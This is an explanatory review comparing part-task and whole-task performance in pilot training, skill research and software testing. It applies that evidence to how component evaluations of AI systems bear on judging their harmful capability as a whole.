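# Part-task and whole-task performance: evidence from skill training and systems testing, and what it means for judging AI harmful capability

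## What counts as a part, a whole and a test of each

Part-task performance is how well a person or machine does one component of a task when practising it or being tested on it separately. Whole-task performance is how well the same person or machine does the complete task. The two often differ. A student pilot may hold the nose steady in one exercise and the wings level in another, but drift off course when doing both at once. A program whose modules all pass their tests can crash on its first day in service. Training psychologists have compared part practice with whole practice since at least the 1950s, often with pilots in mind, and software engineers met the same problem when they began to build large programs out of small ones. People who assess the dangers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because they can often test a system only on parts of the harmful activity that worries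 them.

"Part" and "whole" have no fixed size, so anyone who claims to have tested the whole has to say what the whole is. Wightman (1983), in *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training*, a study for the US Navy, treated the final approach to an aircraft carrier as the whole task and divided it into shorter segments. For a flight school, that approach is itself one part of a flight. Pretschner and Gregor, in *Understanding Integration Testing*, use "unit" for anything from a few lines of code to the electronic controller in a car. They also point out that some properties exist only at a larger scale. For example, testers need at least two drones to observe whether a swarm keeps its minimum distance.

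### Three ways to split a task

Part-task training means practicing some components of a task before the whole task. A 1985 review by Wightman and Lintern grouped the ways of dividing a task into three types, and later researchers have mostly kept their names. In *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training*, Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink (2002) illustrate two of these types with examples from driving.

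Segmentation cuts a task into successive stages, each with a clear beginning and end. Parking and joining a motorway are both segments of driving. Segmentation suits tasks that get harder towards the end. Wightman notes that a pilot who is landing has room for error early in the approach but very little just before touchdown, so a trainee in a simulator can repeat the critical stretch many times without flying the rest.

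Fractionation separates parts of a task that a person normally does at the same time. Drivers check the mirror while steering, so a learner who practises mirror checks in a stationary car is practising a fraction of the task. Similarly, a student pilot can practise pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing up or down) separately before controlling both together.

Simplification keeps the task but makes it easier, as when a learner first drives round an empty car park. Roessingh and colleagues give the example of a simulated air traffic control task with fewer aircraft entering the airspace per minute. A trainer can switch from a fixed easy version to the hard one, or raise the difficulty step by step as the trainee improves.

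Each method leaves out something different. A segment starts from a tidy position, whereas in real driving the car can arrive at the parking space too fast or at a bad angle. A fraction omits the competition for attention that comes from doing several parts at once. A simplified task includes every part but may be too easy to expose the weak one.

In practice the categories overlap. Roessingh and colleagues trained students on Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists built to study complex skills. In the full game the player flies a ship with a joystick, shoots at a rotating fortress, identifies hostile mines by a code letter and keeps track of a limited stock of missiles. The part version kept the flying and shooting but dropped the mental work. This looks like fractionation, because the player does that mental work while flying, and Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task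 Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, classify earlier part-training on Space Fortress that way. But the part version is also an easier version of the same game.

### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

Software engineers test the parts of a product, the connections between them and the whole. Their standard vocabulary comes from bodies such as the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. In *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for ISTQB's entry examination, a unit test (or component test) covers one component in isolation, an integration test covers the interfaces and interactions between components, and a system test covers the behaviour of the entire product, often through end-to-end tasks. Many engineers call system tests end-to-end tests.

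An online shop illustrates the differences. Most of the example comes from the guidance on test levels in NASA's *Software Test Plan*. A unit test checks the function that calculates a customer's discount. An integration test checks that the login module works with the user database. An end-to-end test follows a customer from product search to order and payment.

Practitioners disagree about exactly what an integration test is. Some mean a test of how a group of components behaves together, while others mean a test of the communication between them. Pretschner and Gregor found both meanings in a single standard. Under both definitions, the components being tested are actually connected to each other, which distinguishes an integration test from a unit test.

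A unit seldom works alone, though, so testing it in isolation requires a substitute for whatever it depends on. Engineers call this substitute a test double. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, Trenk and Bly give the example of payment code that checks whether a customer's credit card has expired and then contacts the card service to make the charge. Using the real service in every test would incur large transaction fees, so the tester replaces it with a double that reports success whenever the code contacts it. The tester can then confirm that the code refuses an expired card, since the refusal comes before any contact with the service. The test does not show what happens when the real service is slow or replies in a form that the code's author did not foresee.

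Test doubles come in several kinds. A stub returns answers that the tester has fixed in advance. A fake is a lightweight working version, such as a database that lives only in the computer's memory. In NASA's guidance, stubs replace the modules below the one under test, and drivers replace those above it. Fidelity, the closeness of the double's behaviour to that of the real thing, matters for all of them. Perfect fidelity is often unattainable, which Trenk and Bly accept provided that larger tests also run the real component. Pretschner and Gregor describe integration as the point at which engineers remove the doubles and connect the real parts.

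### Component evaluations of AI systems

A component evaluation tests an AI system on one step or skill from a longer course of action. It might be a set of exam questions about laboratory practice, a short programming exercise, or one stage of a simulated break-in to a computer network. Evaluators use the results as evidence about harmful capability, meaning the ability to carry out a complete harmful course of action or enable a person to do so.

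Evaluators test parts or stand-ins because the whole task is dangerous, costly or illegal to run. They cannot let a system complete a real attack to see whether it succeeds, and they use the credit card double because of cost. The motive is old. Roessingh and colleagues report that part training is usually less efficient than whole training, but they still prefer it where the whole task is dangerous or highly complex and divides easily into parts.

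The terms used in skill training describe tests of harmful AI capability well. Giving a system one stage of an intrusion is segmentation, running it on a practice network without defenders is simplification, and testing its planning apart from the execution that would normally accompany it is fractionation. The evaluator also supplies what the rest of the task would otherwise have to provide, such as a clear statement of the problem, the right files, or a correct result from the previous step. These inputs work as test doubles, and their fidelity matters for the same reason as in systems testing.

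### Practising a part and predicting from a part

Two similar questions about parts and wholes need different evidence. The training question is whether practicing the parts produces skill at the whole. The forecasting question is whether a person's or system's scores on the parts predict how well they would perform the whole with their current skills.

Part-task training is based on the idea that practising the components of a complex skill improves the complex skill. Goettl and Shute, following earlier authors, call this the component fluency hypothesis. It assumes that a complex skill consists of component skills and strategies for organising them, that people can attend to only so much at once, and that fluency in the components is critical to skilled performance of the whole. Testing the hypothesis requires groups that practise differently. In Goettl and Shute's first experiment, one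 group practised component tasks for a desktop flight simulator while another practised the full flying task. When both groups then flew the full task, the component practice had helped, but the whole-task group did better.

Answering the forecasting question requires only scores on the parts and the whole from the same people, with no training. Salthouse and Prill came close to this design in a 1983 experiment described by Goettl and Shute. They trained people on a laboratory task about intersecting trajectories, divided them into high and low performers, and then tested both groups on what they had identified as the task's components. The two groups had similar component scores, but the high performers went through the sequence of components repeatedly, while the low performers went through it once. The experiment covered only one laboratory task and relied on the experimenters' analysis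 of its components, but it is a clear case in which scores on the parts did not reveal a difference in performance on the whole.

The Space Fortress study used an aiming test to predict how well people would learn the game and a part version of the game to train them. Before any training, Roessingh and colleagues gave 51 candidates the aiming test and kept those who scored at least 740 points, because earlier work had shown it to be a reasonable predictor of success in training on the game. Twelve of the selected students then trained for sixteen hours each, and six of them started with the part version. The researchers wanted to measure how practice on the part version affected performance on the whole game.

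Practising a part can improve performance on the whole task even when scores on that part don't predict who will do the whole task well. If every trainee masters a part completely, practice on it may have been essential, but the scores no longer distinguish good performers from bad ones. Conversely, a test of general aptitude may predict performance well even though practising it would be a waste of time. An evaluator who looks at an AI system's component results is trying to predict performance on the whole task, so the large literature on how far skill carries over from part practice (which psychologists call transfer) is only indirectly relevant. It is more directly relevant to a developer who trains a model on separate skills and hopes it will combine them.

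### Inferring from passes and inferring from failures

There are two ways to forecast a whole from its parts. Inferring from passes on the parts that the whole will work assumes that success on the parts is sufficient for success on the whole, while inferring from failures on the parts that the whole will fail assumes that success on the parts is necessary. Either assumption can hold without the other.

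Pretschner and Gregor describe the conditions under which passing component tests would guarantee that the whole system works. Each component must have a specification and meet it, the specifications together must logically imply the specification of the whole, and the connections between components must behave as the design assumes. The whole is then correct by construction and needs no testing. Real projects violate all of these conditions. Specifications are missing or wrong, tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and two components that are each correct on their own can make conflicting assumptions about each other, which is an interface fault.

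A person or system that fails a test of one part may still succeed at the whole. Other components often compensate for a faulty one through error correction or redundancy, as Pretschner and Gregor observe. The part may matter little to the whole; for example, Goettl and Shute found that only some of their component tasks were critical to the full flying task. The test may also demand more of the part than the whole does. An AI system that fails a step might find another way to do the task, or leave that step to the person it is helping.

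The consequences of a wrong inference from part tests depend on whether the evaluator wants the whole to work. An engineer does, so the dangerous mistake is to trust passed part tests and ship a system that fails. For someone assessing harmful capability, a working whole is the bad outcome. This evaluator overstates the danger by wrongly concluding from passed part tests that the whole works, and understates it by wrongly concluding from failed ones that it doesn't.

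### The independence baseline

A system usually succeeds at each step only some of the time. If a task has *n* steps with success rates *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the simplest estimate of the success rate for the whole task is the independence baseline, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step the result is about 90%, and at 90% per step it is about 35%, so small differences in step success rates become large ones over a long task.

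Graves, in *Larger Testing*, another chapter on practice at Google, uses the same arithmetic for test doubles. If doubles that are each only 10% accurate replace two servers in a system, the chance of a bug when engineers put everything together is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. The 10% is illustrative, but the calculation shares the baseline's weakness of treating the two doubles' inaccuracies as independent.

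The baseline assumes one attempt at each step, no recovery from errors, and no dependence between steps. Changing any of these assumptions changes the estimate substantially. If the system detects its failures and gets a second try at each step that is as likely to succeed as the first, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the ten-step task about 97.5% of the time. Recovery, where a later step repairs an earlier mistake, also raises whole-task success above the baseline.

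Dependence between steps can raise or lower the success rate of the whole task. In a ten-step task where each step succeeds in 95% of runs, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same runs. If no two failures fall in the same run, half the runs contain a failure, so the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. The component scores alone do not determine where in that range the true rate lies.

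Even that range assumes that each step succeeds as often within the whole task as it does alone. A step that succeeds 95% of the time from a clean start may do worse when it starts from the state the previous step left, and if each step slips to 90%, the success rate for the whole task falls to 35%. This is why the baseline is more useful for comparison than for prediction. If evaluators can run the whole task and see 40% where the component scores multiply to 60%, the system has lost performance in joining the steps. If they see 85%, the system is retrying, recovering from errors, or failing repeatedly in the same attempts, and the component scores alone would have led them to underrate it.

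## Part practice against whole practice: how transfer is measured and what it shows

Training psychologists can usually run the whole task, because a simulated landing or a video game is harmless. They can therefore measure what a learner loses by practising only the parts, and their standard method is the transfer experiment.

### The transfer experiment

In the simplest transfer experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people who have never done the task to two groups. One group practises the parts and the other practises the whole task for the same amount of time. Both groups then perform the whole task under identical conditions, and the researcher compares their scores.

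Wightman followed this plan in his carrier-landing study. To balance the groups, he had 40 male students play an Atari air combat game before training, because earlier researchers had found that scores on it correlate with performance in simulated carrier landings. He then put equal numbers of high and low scorers into each training condition. Every student flew 48 practice approaches, and an instructor commented after each one. They returned later, almost all the next day, to fly the complete approach from 6,000 feet.

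Researchers equate practice between groups in different ways. Wightman equalised the number of attempts, so students who flew short segments spent less time flying than students who flew the full approach. Roessingh and colleagues equalised hours in their Space Fortress study. Others train everyone to a fixed standard and compare how long it takes. Equalising attempts gives people who practise short segments less practice time, which makes a result in their favour more convincing.

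The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose people who have never practised a flying game score 40 points on it, a group that practised the parts for ten hours scores 70, and a group that practised the whole game for ten hours scores 80. The part group scores 30 points more than the beginners, which is transfer in the ordinary sense. It scores 10 points less than the whole group, and researchers call this second comparison differential transfer because it compares two kinds of practice. Combined, the two comparisons show that part practice produced 75% of the gain from whole practice (30 of 40 points).

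Most of the literature reports only the differential comparison. Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, express it as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (trained group's performance) ÷ (control group's performance)

When the control group practises the whole task, a ratio of 1 means that the two methods worked equally well, and 1.3 means that the part group did 30% better. In the example the ratio is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875, so the part group did 12.5% worse. They still learned a great deal, but they would have learned more by spending the same ten hours on the whole game. Part practice would be harmful in the strict sense only if the group scored below 40, the score of people with no practice. Some authors call any ratio below 1 "negative transfer", which readers can easily mistake for harm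 in this strict sense.

In 1962, Briggs and Naylor compared four ways of training people on a tracking task, in which the learner uses a control to hold a pointer on target. As Goettl and Shute describe it, some male undergraduates practised with simple control dynamics, meaning that the pointer's response to the control was easy to predict, before they moved to the harder version. Their practice transferred positively, but they gained less than they would have from practising the harder version throughout.

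The transfer ratio has a weakness, which is that it depends on where the scale starts. If the game awarded everyone a bonus of 100 points, the scores would be 170 and 180 and the ratio would rise to 0.94, although nobody had learned anything more. A second measure, Hedges' *g*, avoids this problem by dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of scores within them:

*g* = (part group's mean − whole group's mean) ÷ (pooled standard deviation)

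A correction then shrinks the result slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, *g* is (70 − 80) ÷ 20, or −0.5. If the trainees vary more and the standard deviation is 50, *g* is only −0.2, while the ratio is 0.875 in both cases. The ratio is easier to explain to a flight school and needs only the group averages, whereas *g* also needs standard deviations, which many older papers leave out.

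### Complexity and organization

*A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training* (Teague, Gittelman and Park, 1994), another report for the Army, traces the research back to Steffens, who found in 1900 that people memorised poetry better by learning a whole stanza than by learning it in pieces. Many of the studies that followed were poor, and some had only one subject, who was sometimes the experimenter. Results up to the early 1930s slightly favoured whole practice. Researchers then began to ask which features of a task determine whether part or whole practice works better.

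Naylor reviewed the studies from 1930 to 1960 and settled on two features of a task, complexity and organization. Complexity is roughly how much each component demands of the learner by itself. Organization is how much the components depend on one another. Changing gear in a car is highly organized, because when to press the clutch depends on what the driver is doing with the gear lever. Sorting letters while watching a kettle has almost no organization.

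Naylor and Briggs (1963), in *Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency*, tested complexity and organization together. Learners did a Markov prediction task, predicting the next event in a series where the odds depend on the current event. The task varied in complexity (simpler or more complex) and organization (dimensions independent or related). Learners practised either the whole task or its parts on a progressive schedule, starting with one component and adding the others in turn. Combining the two levels of each task feature with the two practice methods gave eight groups, all of which ended on the whole task.

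The results supported Naylor and Briggs's hypothesis that whole practice should be better for a highly organized task, one whose components depend on one another, however complex the task is. If the components are independent, part practice should overtake whole practice as complexity increases. A learner who practices only one of several dependent components cannot learn how they connect, and making the task harder does not help. But a learner loses nothing by separating independent components, and practicing them one at a time helps more as each component gets harder.

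This became the standard advice, but Stammers argued in 1980 that few researchers had tested the hypothesis directly and that some who had, in 1968 and 1969, got contrary results. He blamed the definitions, because nobody had said how to measure complexity or organization outside a laboratory task built to vary them. Two researchers could therefore classify the same task differently and both claim support. In his own experiment, 72 undergraduates tracked a dot on a screen. Early in learning, whole practice was better as complexity rose, but the difference later disappeared.

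Teague and colleagues also listed experiments in which part practice worked better on tasks where the hypothesis seems to favour whole practice. Part practice was better in seven of the eight experiments in their table. These include experiments with 61 students without musical experience learning to play a keyboard, 96 young men playing a computer game, and 30 women with mild intellectual disabilities learning to thread an industrial sewing machine.

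The tally is weaker evidence than it appears. In one of the seven experiments, the comparison method was adaptive training, in which difficulty adjusts to the learner's progress, and another measured how well six-year-olds retained a concept. Threading a sewing machine is a chain of separate steps, so by Naylor and Briggs's own account part practice should work well for it. The list came from a database search with no stated rule for which experiments to include, and it gives no effect sizes. It does show that "whole practice is better for organized tasks" has exceptions. The carrier landing is one of the most useful because Wightman reported it in detail.

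### Why segments won in the carrier landing

Landing on a carrier requires three tracking tasks at once. The pilot follows the glideslope (the correct angle of descent) by adjusting the throttle, holds the angle of the wing to the airflow by moving the stick forwards and back, and lines up with the centre of the deck by moving the stick sideways. The combined task looks highly organized. The whole-practice group flew all 48 approaches from 6,000 feet. The segment group flew 16 from 2,000 feet, then 16 from 4,000 and finally 16 from 6,000. This schedule is called backward chaining because the learner learns the last stage first.

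On the later test, the segment group flew more accurately. Over the last 1,000 feet, its typical glideslope error was 0.92 degrees, compared with 1.33 for the whole-practice group, and its typical line-up error was 17 feet, compared with 23. The groups did not differ in how well they held the angle to the airflow. Both groups had flown the last 1,000 feet, the hardest stretch, equally often in training, and the segment group had spent less time flying overall.

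Students who had scored low on the Atari game gained the most from segment practice, a difference that an average over all students hides. Among high scorers, the whole-practice group caught up, and by the last block of test flights both groups had a glideslope error of 0.64 degrees. Among low scorers, the whole-practice group got worse during the test and finished at 1.98 degrees, while the segment group finished at 1.01.

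Wightman offered two explanations. The first is that a student who starts 2,000 feet out begins on the correct path, so any error he sees comes from what he has just done. A student who starts from 6,000 feet is still correcting earlier mistakes when he reaches the hard part, so he has more trouble telling which action caused which error. The second is that the student's reward comes at touchdown, when he learns whether he has succeeded, and backward chaining puts the practised actions close to that moment. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because the hardest stage of a carrier landing is also the last. Testing a task whose hardest stage comes early would separate them.

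Whether this counts against Naylor and Briggs depends on where one looks for organization. Wightman cut the approach by distance, so students still had to manage all three tracking jobs together in every segment, and he never separated the components that depend on one another most closely. A better test of the hypothesis would give some students throttle practice alone and others stick practice alone. The experiment does show that calling a task "organized" is not enough to predict the effect of part practice, since a task's components can be tightly linked at each moment while the links between its stages are fairly loose.

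Wightman also tested simplification in the same experiment. The aircraft responds to the throttle after a lag, which is the main reason the glideslope is hard to follow. Half the students began with a lightly fuelled, responsive aircraft and moved to heavier ones over the three blocks of training. This did not help, and it made students with low Atari scores worse. Their glideslope errors near the ship were 1.67 degrees, against 0.97 for low scorers who had trained with the normal lag throughout. The other way of dividing the landing did improve performance on the whole task.

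The data from that experiment were probably published twice. The 1987 article by Wightman and Sistrunk that Teague and colleagues cite also describes 40 male students landing on a simulated carrier, with the same result, so the two reports should count as one study.

### The 2013 meta-analysis

Single experiments do not show how part practice usually compares with whole practice, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages effects across studies and checks whether they vary with features of the task or the trainees. Fontana and colleagues did this for part practice of physical skills in 2009. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies*, emphasized cognitive skills and drew mostly on different experiments.

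Plott and colleagues summarise the results in figures that also include the Army's own later experiments. The figures cover 22 studies with 65 contrasts, each comparing part practice with whole practice. The tasks included tracking, simulated driving, Morse code, learning poetry and preparing legal presentations. The analysts left out studies of schoolchildren and elderly people, because the Army wanted results that would apply to soldiers.

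| Contrasts | Transfer ratio | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All part practice against whole practice | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts that people perform at the same time in the whole task | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| More difficult tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Less difficult tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Experienced trainees | 0.84 | −0.93 |
| Novices | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| Instructor present | 0.85 | −0.43 |
| Instructor absent | 1.11 | +0.40 |

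The effect of part practice depends most on the timing of the parts. When the parts follow one another in the whole task, part practice was on average as effective as whole practice. When people must do the parts simultaneously, it was 29% less effective. Both measures show this pattern, and the 1985 narrative review by Wightman and Lintern also found it. Variable-priority training, in which learners do the whole task while shifting their emphasis from one component to another, did better than ordinary whole practice, with a transfer ratio of 1.27.

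The overall loss from part practice is less certain. A ratio of 0.87 is a noticeable loss, while a *g* of −0.06 is close to zero, and only the ratio is statistically significantly different from no effect. Plott and colleagues regard the two measures as consistent because they point in the same direction, which is a generous reading. In a single experiment, a 13% shortfall would produce a *g* of −0.06 only if the standard deviation were more than twice the whole-practice group's average score, and few tests give scores that scattered. The two averages more likely differ because they cover different sets of contrasts. All 65 contrasts supplied a ratio, but only 35 reported enough statistics to calculate *g*. The other 30 may have had larger losses, or smaller samples and noisier results, and we can't tell which from the summary figures.

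The analysts also treated all 65 contrasts as independent evidence, although they came from only 22 studies, or about three per study. Three measures taken from the same forty trainees are affected by the same chance differences in who was chosen, so they provide less evidence than three separate experiments. If contrasts within a study always moved together, the analysts would in effect have had 22 observations, and the true margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide as the one they calculated. The real margin lies between the two. This matters little for a large effect, such as the disadvantage for concurrent parts, but it could easily mean that chance might explain a modest overall disadvantage.

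The other rows of the table need the same caution. The effect of difficulty fits the complexity half of the Naylor and Briggs hypothesis, since the disadvantage of part practice is smaller when the task is hard. It also fits cognitive load theory, on which Wickens and colleagues based their predictions. In that theory, a method that lightens the load frees attention for learning, and the benefit should be greatest for novices and hard tasks. The evidence on experience is weak, because the ratio is 0.84 for both experienced trainees and novices, and the groups differ only in *g*. Both ratios are also below the overall 0.87, as are the ratios for difficult and less difficult tasks, so these comparisons must include only some of the contrasts.

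Part practice reduced transfer when an instructor was present and improved it when one was absent, which nobody had predicted. Other training methods in the same project showed a similar pattern. Plott and colleagues speculate that instructors and training software sometimes gave trainees conflicting feedback.

The project also examined practice that begins easy and gets harder. On average, raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule lowered trainees' performance on the final test by 23%, while raising it as each trainee improved increased performance by 36%. Consistent with these averages, Wightman's fixed schedule of increasing lag hurt the students who had the most trouble keeping up.

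Most of the experiments did not measure how well people performed later. *Part-Task Training versus Whole-Task Training for Simple versus Complex Tasks*, a master's thesis by Hillman (2020), notes that researchers are still debating which method is better for complex tasks and that most of them have neglected retention. Retention matters because the better of two methods at first can be the worse one later, as happened with Stammers's dot trackers.

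### From a simulator to a live robot

In almost all the experiments in the meta-analysis, people were tested on the same task they had trained on, using the same equipment. None of them had people practise parts of a task in a simulator and then do the whole task on real equipment, which is what armies and airlines need to know about. McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment for the Army, reported in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*.

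Thirty-nine people learned to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control through a model town while spotting other vehicles and identifying each as friendly, enemy or neutral. Driving and spotting happen at the same time but compete only for the driver's attention, unlike operating a clutch and gear lever, where each action physically affects the other. The researchers chose this kind of task because earlier studies had mostly covered components that follow one another or interact directly.

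One group practised the whole task in a simulator, a second practised the three parts separately, and a third practised the parts and then the whole. Everyone repeated the full-length exercises until they met a standard. A week later they drove a real radio-controlled car with cameras until they completed a run within a time limit and without collisions, wrong turns or mistakes about vehicles. A fourth group also practised only the parts in the simulator, but got extra part practice on the day of the test, driving the real car for a few short runs and spotting and identifying vehicles in images taken from the car.

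Of the 39 people, 29 reached the standard on the live robot, and the four groups did not differ reliably in how many succeeded. The table gives average times in minutes for the 29 who succeeded.

| Practice before the live test | Simulator | Live session | Time on the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in simulator | 24.5 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 35.4 |
| Parts in simulator | 35.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
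| Parts, then whole task, in simulator | 30.3 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 47.2 |
| Parts in simulator, then parts live | 38.3 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 58.2 |

With practice only in the simulator, whole practice was quicker than part practice at every stage, but the differences on the live robot were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two methods are equal, because an experiment with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations. The meta-analysis found a smaller average disadvantage for part practice when the parts are performed at the same time (*g* = −0.35), and an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 130 people per group. The result is compatible with a disadvantage of that size and with none.

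The extra live practice had a clearer effect. People who got it needed 2.4 runs on average to reach the standard, against 4.1 for those who had practised only the parts in the simulator. On their first live run they had 2 collisions on average, against 9. McDermott and colleagues also measured transfer as time saved:

percent transfer = (time to reach the standard without the extra practice − time with it) ÷ (time without it)

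The whole-task runs took 15.0 minutes without the extra practice and 6.2 minutes with it, a saving of 59%. The extra practice took 13.8 minutes, so it saved only 0.64 minutes per minute of practice. But less than two of those minutes were on the robot, so it saved more than five minutes per minute of robot time. For an army with many trainees and few robots, the extra practice could be worthwhile even though the group that did it took the longest in total.

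McDermott and colleagues argue that practising the parts, and not just the extra time, produced the gain. They reason that people who had already mastered driving the live car could use the whole-task runs to learn to combine driving with watching, while the others had to learn everything at once. This is plausible, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. The live car had a different hand controller from the simulator, and the extra practice gave one group a chance to get used to it. That group was also the only one trained on the day of the test. The researchers say the experiment needed a group that trained on the whole task with the live car from the start.

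## When the parts must be done at the same time

In the meta-analysis, part practice was much less effective than whole practice when people had to do the parts at the same time, as the robot drivers did. Doing the parts together makes extra demands that learners don't face when they practise one part at a time.

### What separate practice leaves out

Two tasks done at the same time compete for attention. A driver who is reading a road sign is not watching the car in front, and the longer the sign takes to read, the later the driver brakes. Choosing a response to one task also tends to delay choosing a response to the other, even when a different hand carries out each. The performer therefore has to learn to make decisions that don't arise when practising one task alone: when to attend to each task, how long each can go unattended, and which to neglect when both are urgent.

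*The Role of Practice in Dual-Task Performance* (Schneider and Detweiler, 1987) models how people learn to combine two tasks. In the model, people who practise both tasks together develop seven ways of coping that do not appear when they practise each task alone. For example, they postpone or drop the less urgent task, load information into memory before a busy moment, give up strategies that take too much effort, and switch quickly between the tasks.

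*Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training, describes a related gap that Charney and Reder pointed out in 1987. If an exercise always makes it obvious which procedure to use, trainees never learn to recognise when a procedure applies. Practising a part alone is an extreme case, since there is only one procedure to use.

Experiments suggest that people learn to combine tasks mainly by practising them together. In *An Investigation of Varying Amounts of Component-Task Practice on Dual-Task Performance* (1980), people practised tasks singly and in pairs for different amounts of time. Practice on the single tasks contributed little to their later performance on the pair, while the amount of paired practice made a large difference.

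Bender, Filmer and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer*, ran a more detailed comparison with 39 people. The whole task was to do continuous on-screen tracking while judging shapes. One group practised both tasks together for 72 three-minute trials over six sessions. The other practised them separately for the same total time, with 36 trials on each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after training. The cost of combining is the drop in shape accuracy plus the drop in tracking accuracy when people do both tasks at once instead of one.

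| Measure | Practised together: before | After | Practised separately: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes alone | 85.1 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| Shapes while tracking | 67.8 | 78.3 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| Tracking alone | 80.7 | 85.9 | 79.7 | 85.6 |
| Tracking while judging shapes | 82.2 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 85.4 |
| Cost of combining | 15.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 16.7 |

After training, the groups were almost equal at each task alone, so an examiner who tested only the parts would have rated them the same. But when they did both tasks at once, the group that had practised them together judged 78% of the shapes correctly, and the other group 72%. Almost all of the drop in performance from doing both at once was on the shapes, since both groups kept their tracking steady.

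Separate practice still raised shape accuracy during tracking by 5 points, about half the gain from joint practice. This gain came from better shape judgement in general, because the loss in performance from combining the tasks did not shrink. People who practised the tasks together did twice as many trials of each, but this probably matters little for the shape task, because the group that practised separately had already reached its ceiling on that task after one session.

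### Whether time-sharing is a skill of its own

People can get better at doing two tasks at the same time because each task has become easier, or because they have learned how to combine them. Psychologists call this second ability time-sharing skill. If it doesn't depend on the particular tasks, practice at combining one pair should help with combining another.

*The Identification and Transfer of Timesharing Skills* (Damos and Wickens, 1980) reports an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. One pair of tasks combined short-term memory with classification, and the other combined two identical tracking tasks. There were three groups of 16 people, one of which practised the tasks in each pair together. The test is demanding because the two pairs have little in common apart from the need to do two tasks at once. An earlier conference paper on the same question, *A quasi-linear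 control theory analysis of timesharing skills* (Damos and Wickens, 1977), named two skills that a person might learn from one pair and use in another, processing both tasks in parallel and switching rapidly between them.

Most laboratory studies since then suggest that people learn to combine tasks, but that the skill carries over little beyond the tasks they practised. Bender and colleagues gave participants six other tests of attention and response control before and after training, and the group that had practised two tasks at once did no better on them than the other group. They also describe earlier studies in which the skill carried over to a new pair of tasks if only one of the two changed, but not if both did. Anguera and colleagues trained older adults on a driving game and found broader benefits for working memory and sustained attention, but the skill still did not carry over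 to a new pair of tasks.

Researchers have also disputed whether people differ in a general time-sharing ability, which would make some people better at combining tasks of any kind. Skill at the component tasks can look like such an ability. An experienced pilot can hold a conversation while flying because flying takes little of the pilot's attention, and a novice who cannot may be just as good at combining tasks in general. Wickens, Mountford and Schreiner (1981), in *Multiple Resources, Task-Hemispheric Integrity, and Individual Differences in Time-Sharing*, had 40 people perform four information-processing tasks and found little concrete evidence of a general ability. Their results better fitted the idea that people have several separate pools of attention, so how well two tasks combine depends on whether they draw on the same pool.

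Ackerman, Schneider and Wickens (1984), in *Deciding the Existence of a Time-Sharing Ability*, argued that neither this study nor the others available could settle whether such an ability exists. They criticised how researchers had chosen and scored tasks, controlled practice, dealt with unreliable measurements and used correlations. When they reanalysed the data, they could not rule out a general ability. Wickens co-wrote both papers, so he was partly criticising his own earlier analysis.

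A simplified calculation shows why unreliable measurement matters. Suppose that people's scores on two different pairs of tasks, A and B, correlate at 0.5. To see whether anything beyond single-task skill (S) lies behind this correlation, a researcher calculates the partial correlation, which removes the part that S explains:

partial correlation = (*r*AB − *r*AS × *r*BS) ÷ √((1 − *r*AS²) × (1 − *r*BS²))

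If single-task skill correlates at 0.7 with both pairs, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02, which shows no sign of a general ability. But if noise in the single-task tests lowers the measured correlations with A and B to 0.5, the partial correlation becomes (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.33, which looks like a general ability although the people have not changed. Noise in the paired scores has the opposite effect and can hide a real ability. *Demonstration of a Statistical Method for Isolating Timesharing Components* applied a version of this method to the 1981 data, using partial correlations to remove single-task skill before looking for common factors in what remained.

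To predict performance on a new combination of tasks, it is safer to test that combination itself. A test on one combination would be a good guide to the rest if there were a strong general ability to combine tasks, but the evidence for such an ability is mixed, and practice at combining tasks carries over little to other combinations.

### Space Fortress

Psychologists needed a task that was complex enough to resemble real work but that people would still practise for many hours. Mane and Donchin (1989) describe in *The Space Fortress Game* how their laboratory built the game for this purpose, adding and evaluating difficulties that earlier research on skill had identified. Every participant in a project on learning strategies used the same version, so the project's studies are easier to compare than most in this literature.

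The rules make the parts interfere with one another. To destroy the fortress, a player must hit it ten times with at least a quarter of a second between shots, then twice in quick succession. Firing too quickly before the ten hits are complete resets the count. Meanwhile the player must keep the ship inside a set area at a moderate speed, though it drifts without friction and has no brakes. The player also has to remember three letters that mark hostile mines and watch a stream of symbols for two dollar signs in a row, which signal a bonus. *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game* lists four subscores that make up the total: destruction of the fortress, the ship's speed, its position and the handling of mines.

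The game takes up attention even after long practice. In *Working Memory in the Acquisition of Complex Cognitive Skills* (1989), highly trained players did worse when they also had to make regularly paced responses or hold extra material in memory, but not when they had to speak or tap in response to an occasional signal. Whether an additional task disrupts play therefore depends on what that task demands.

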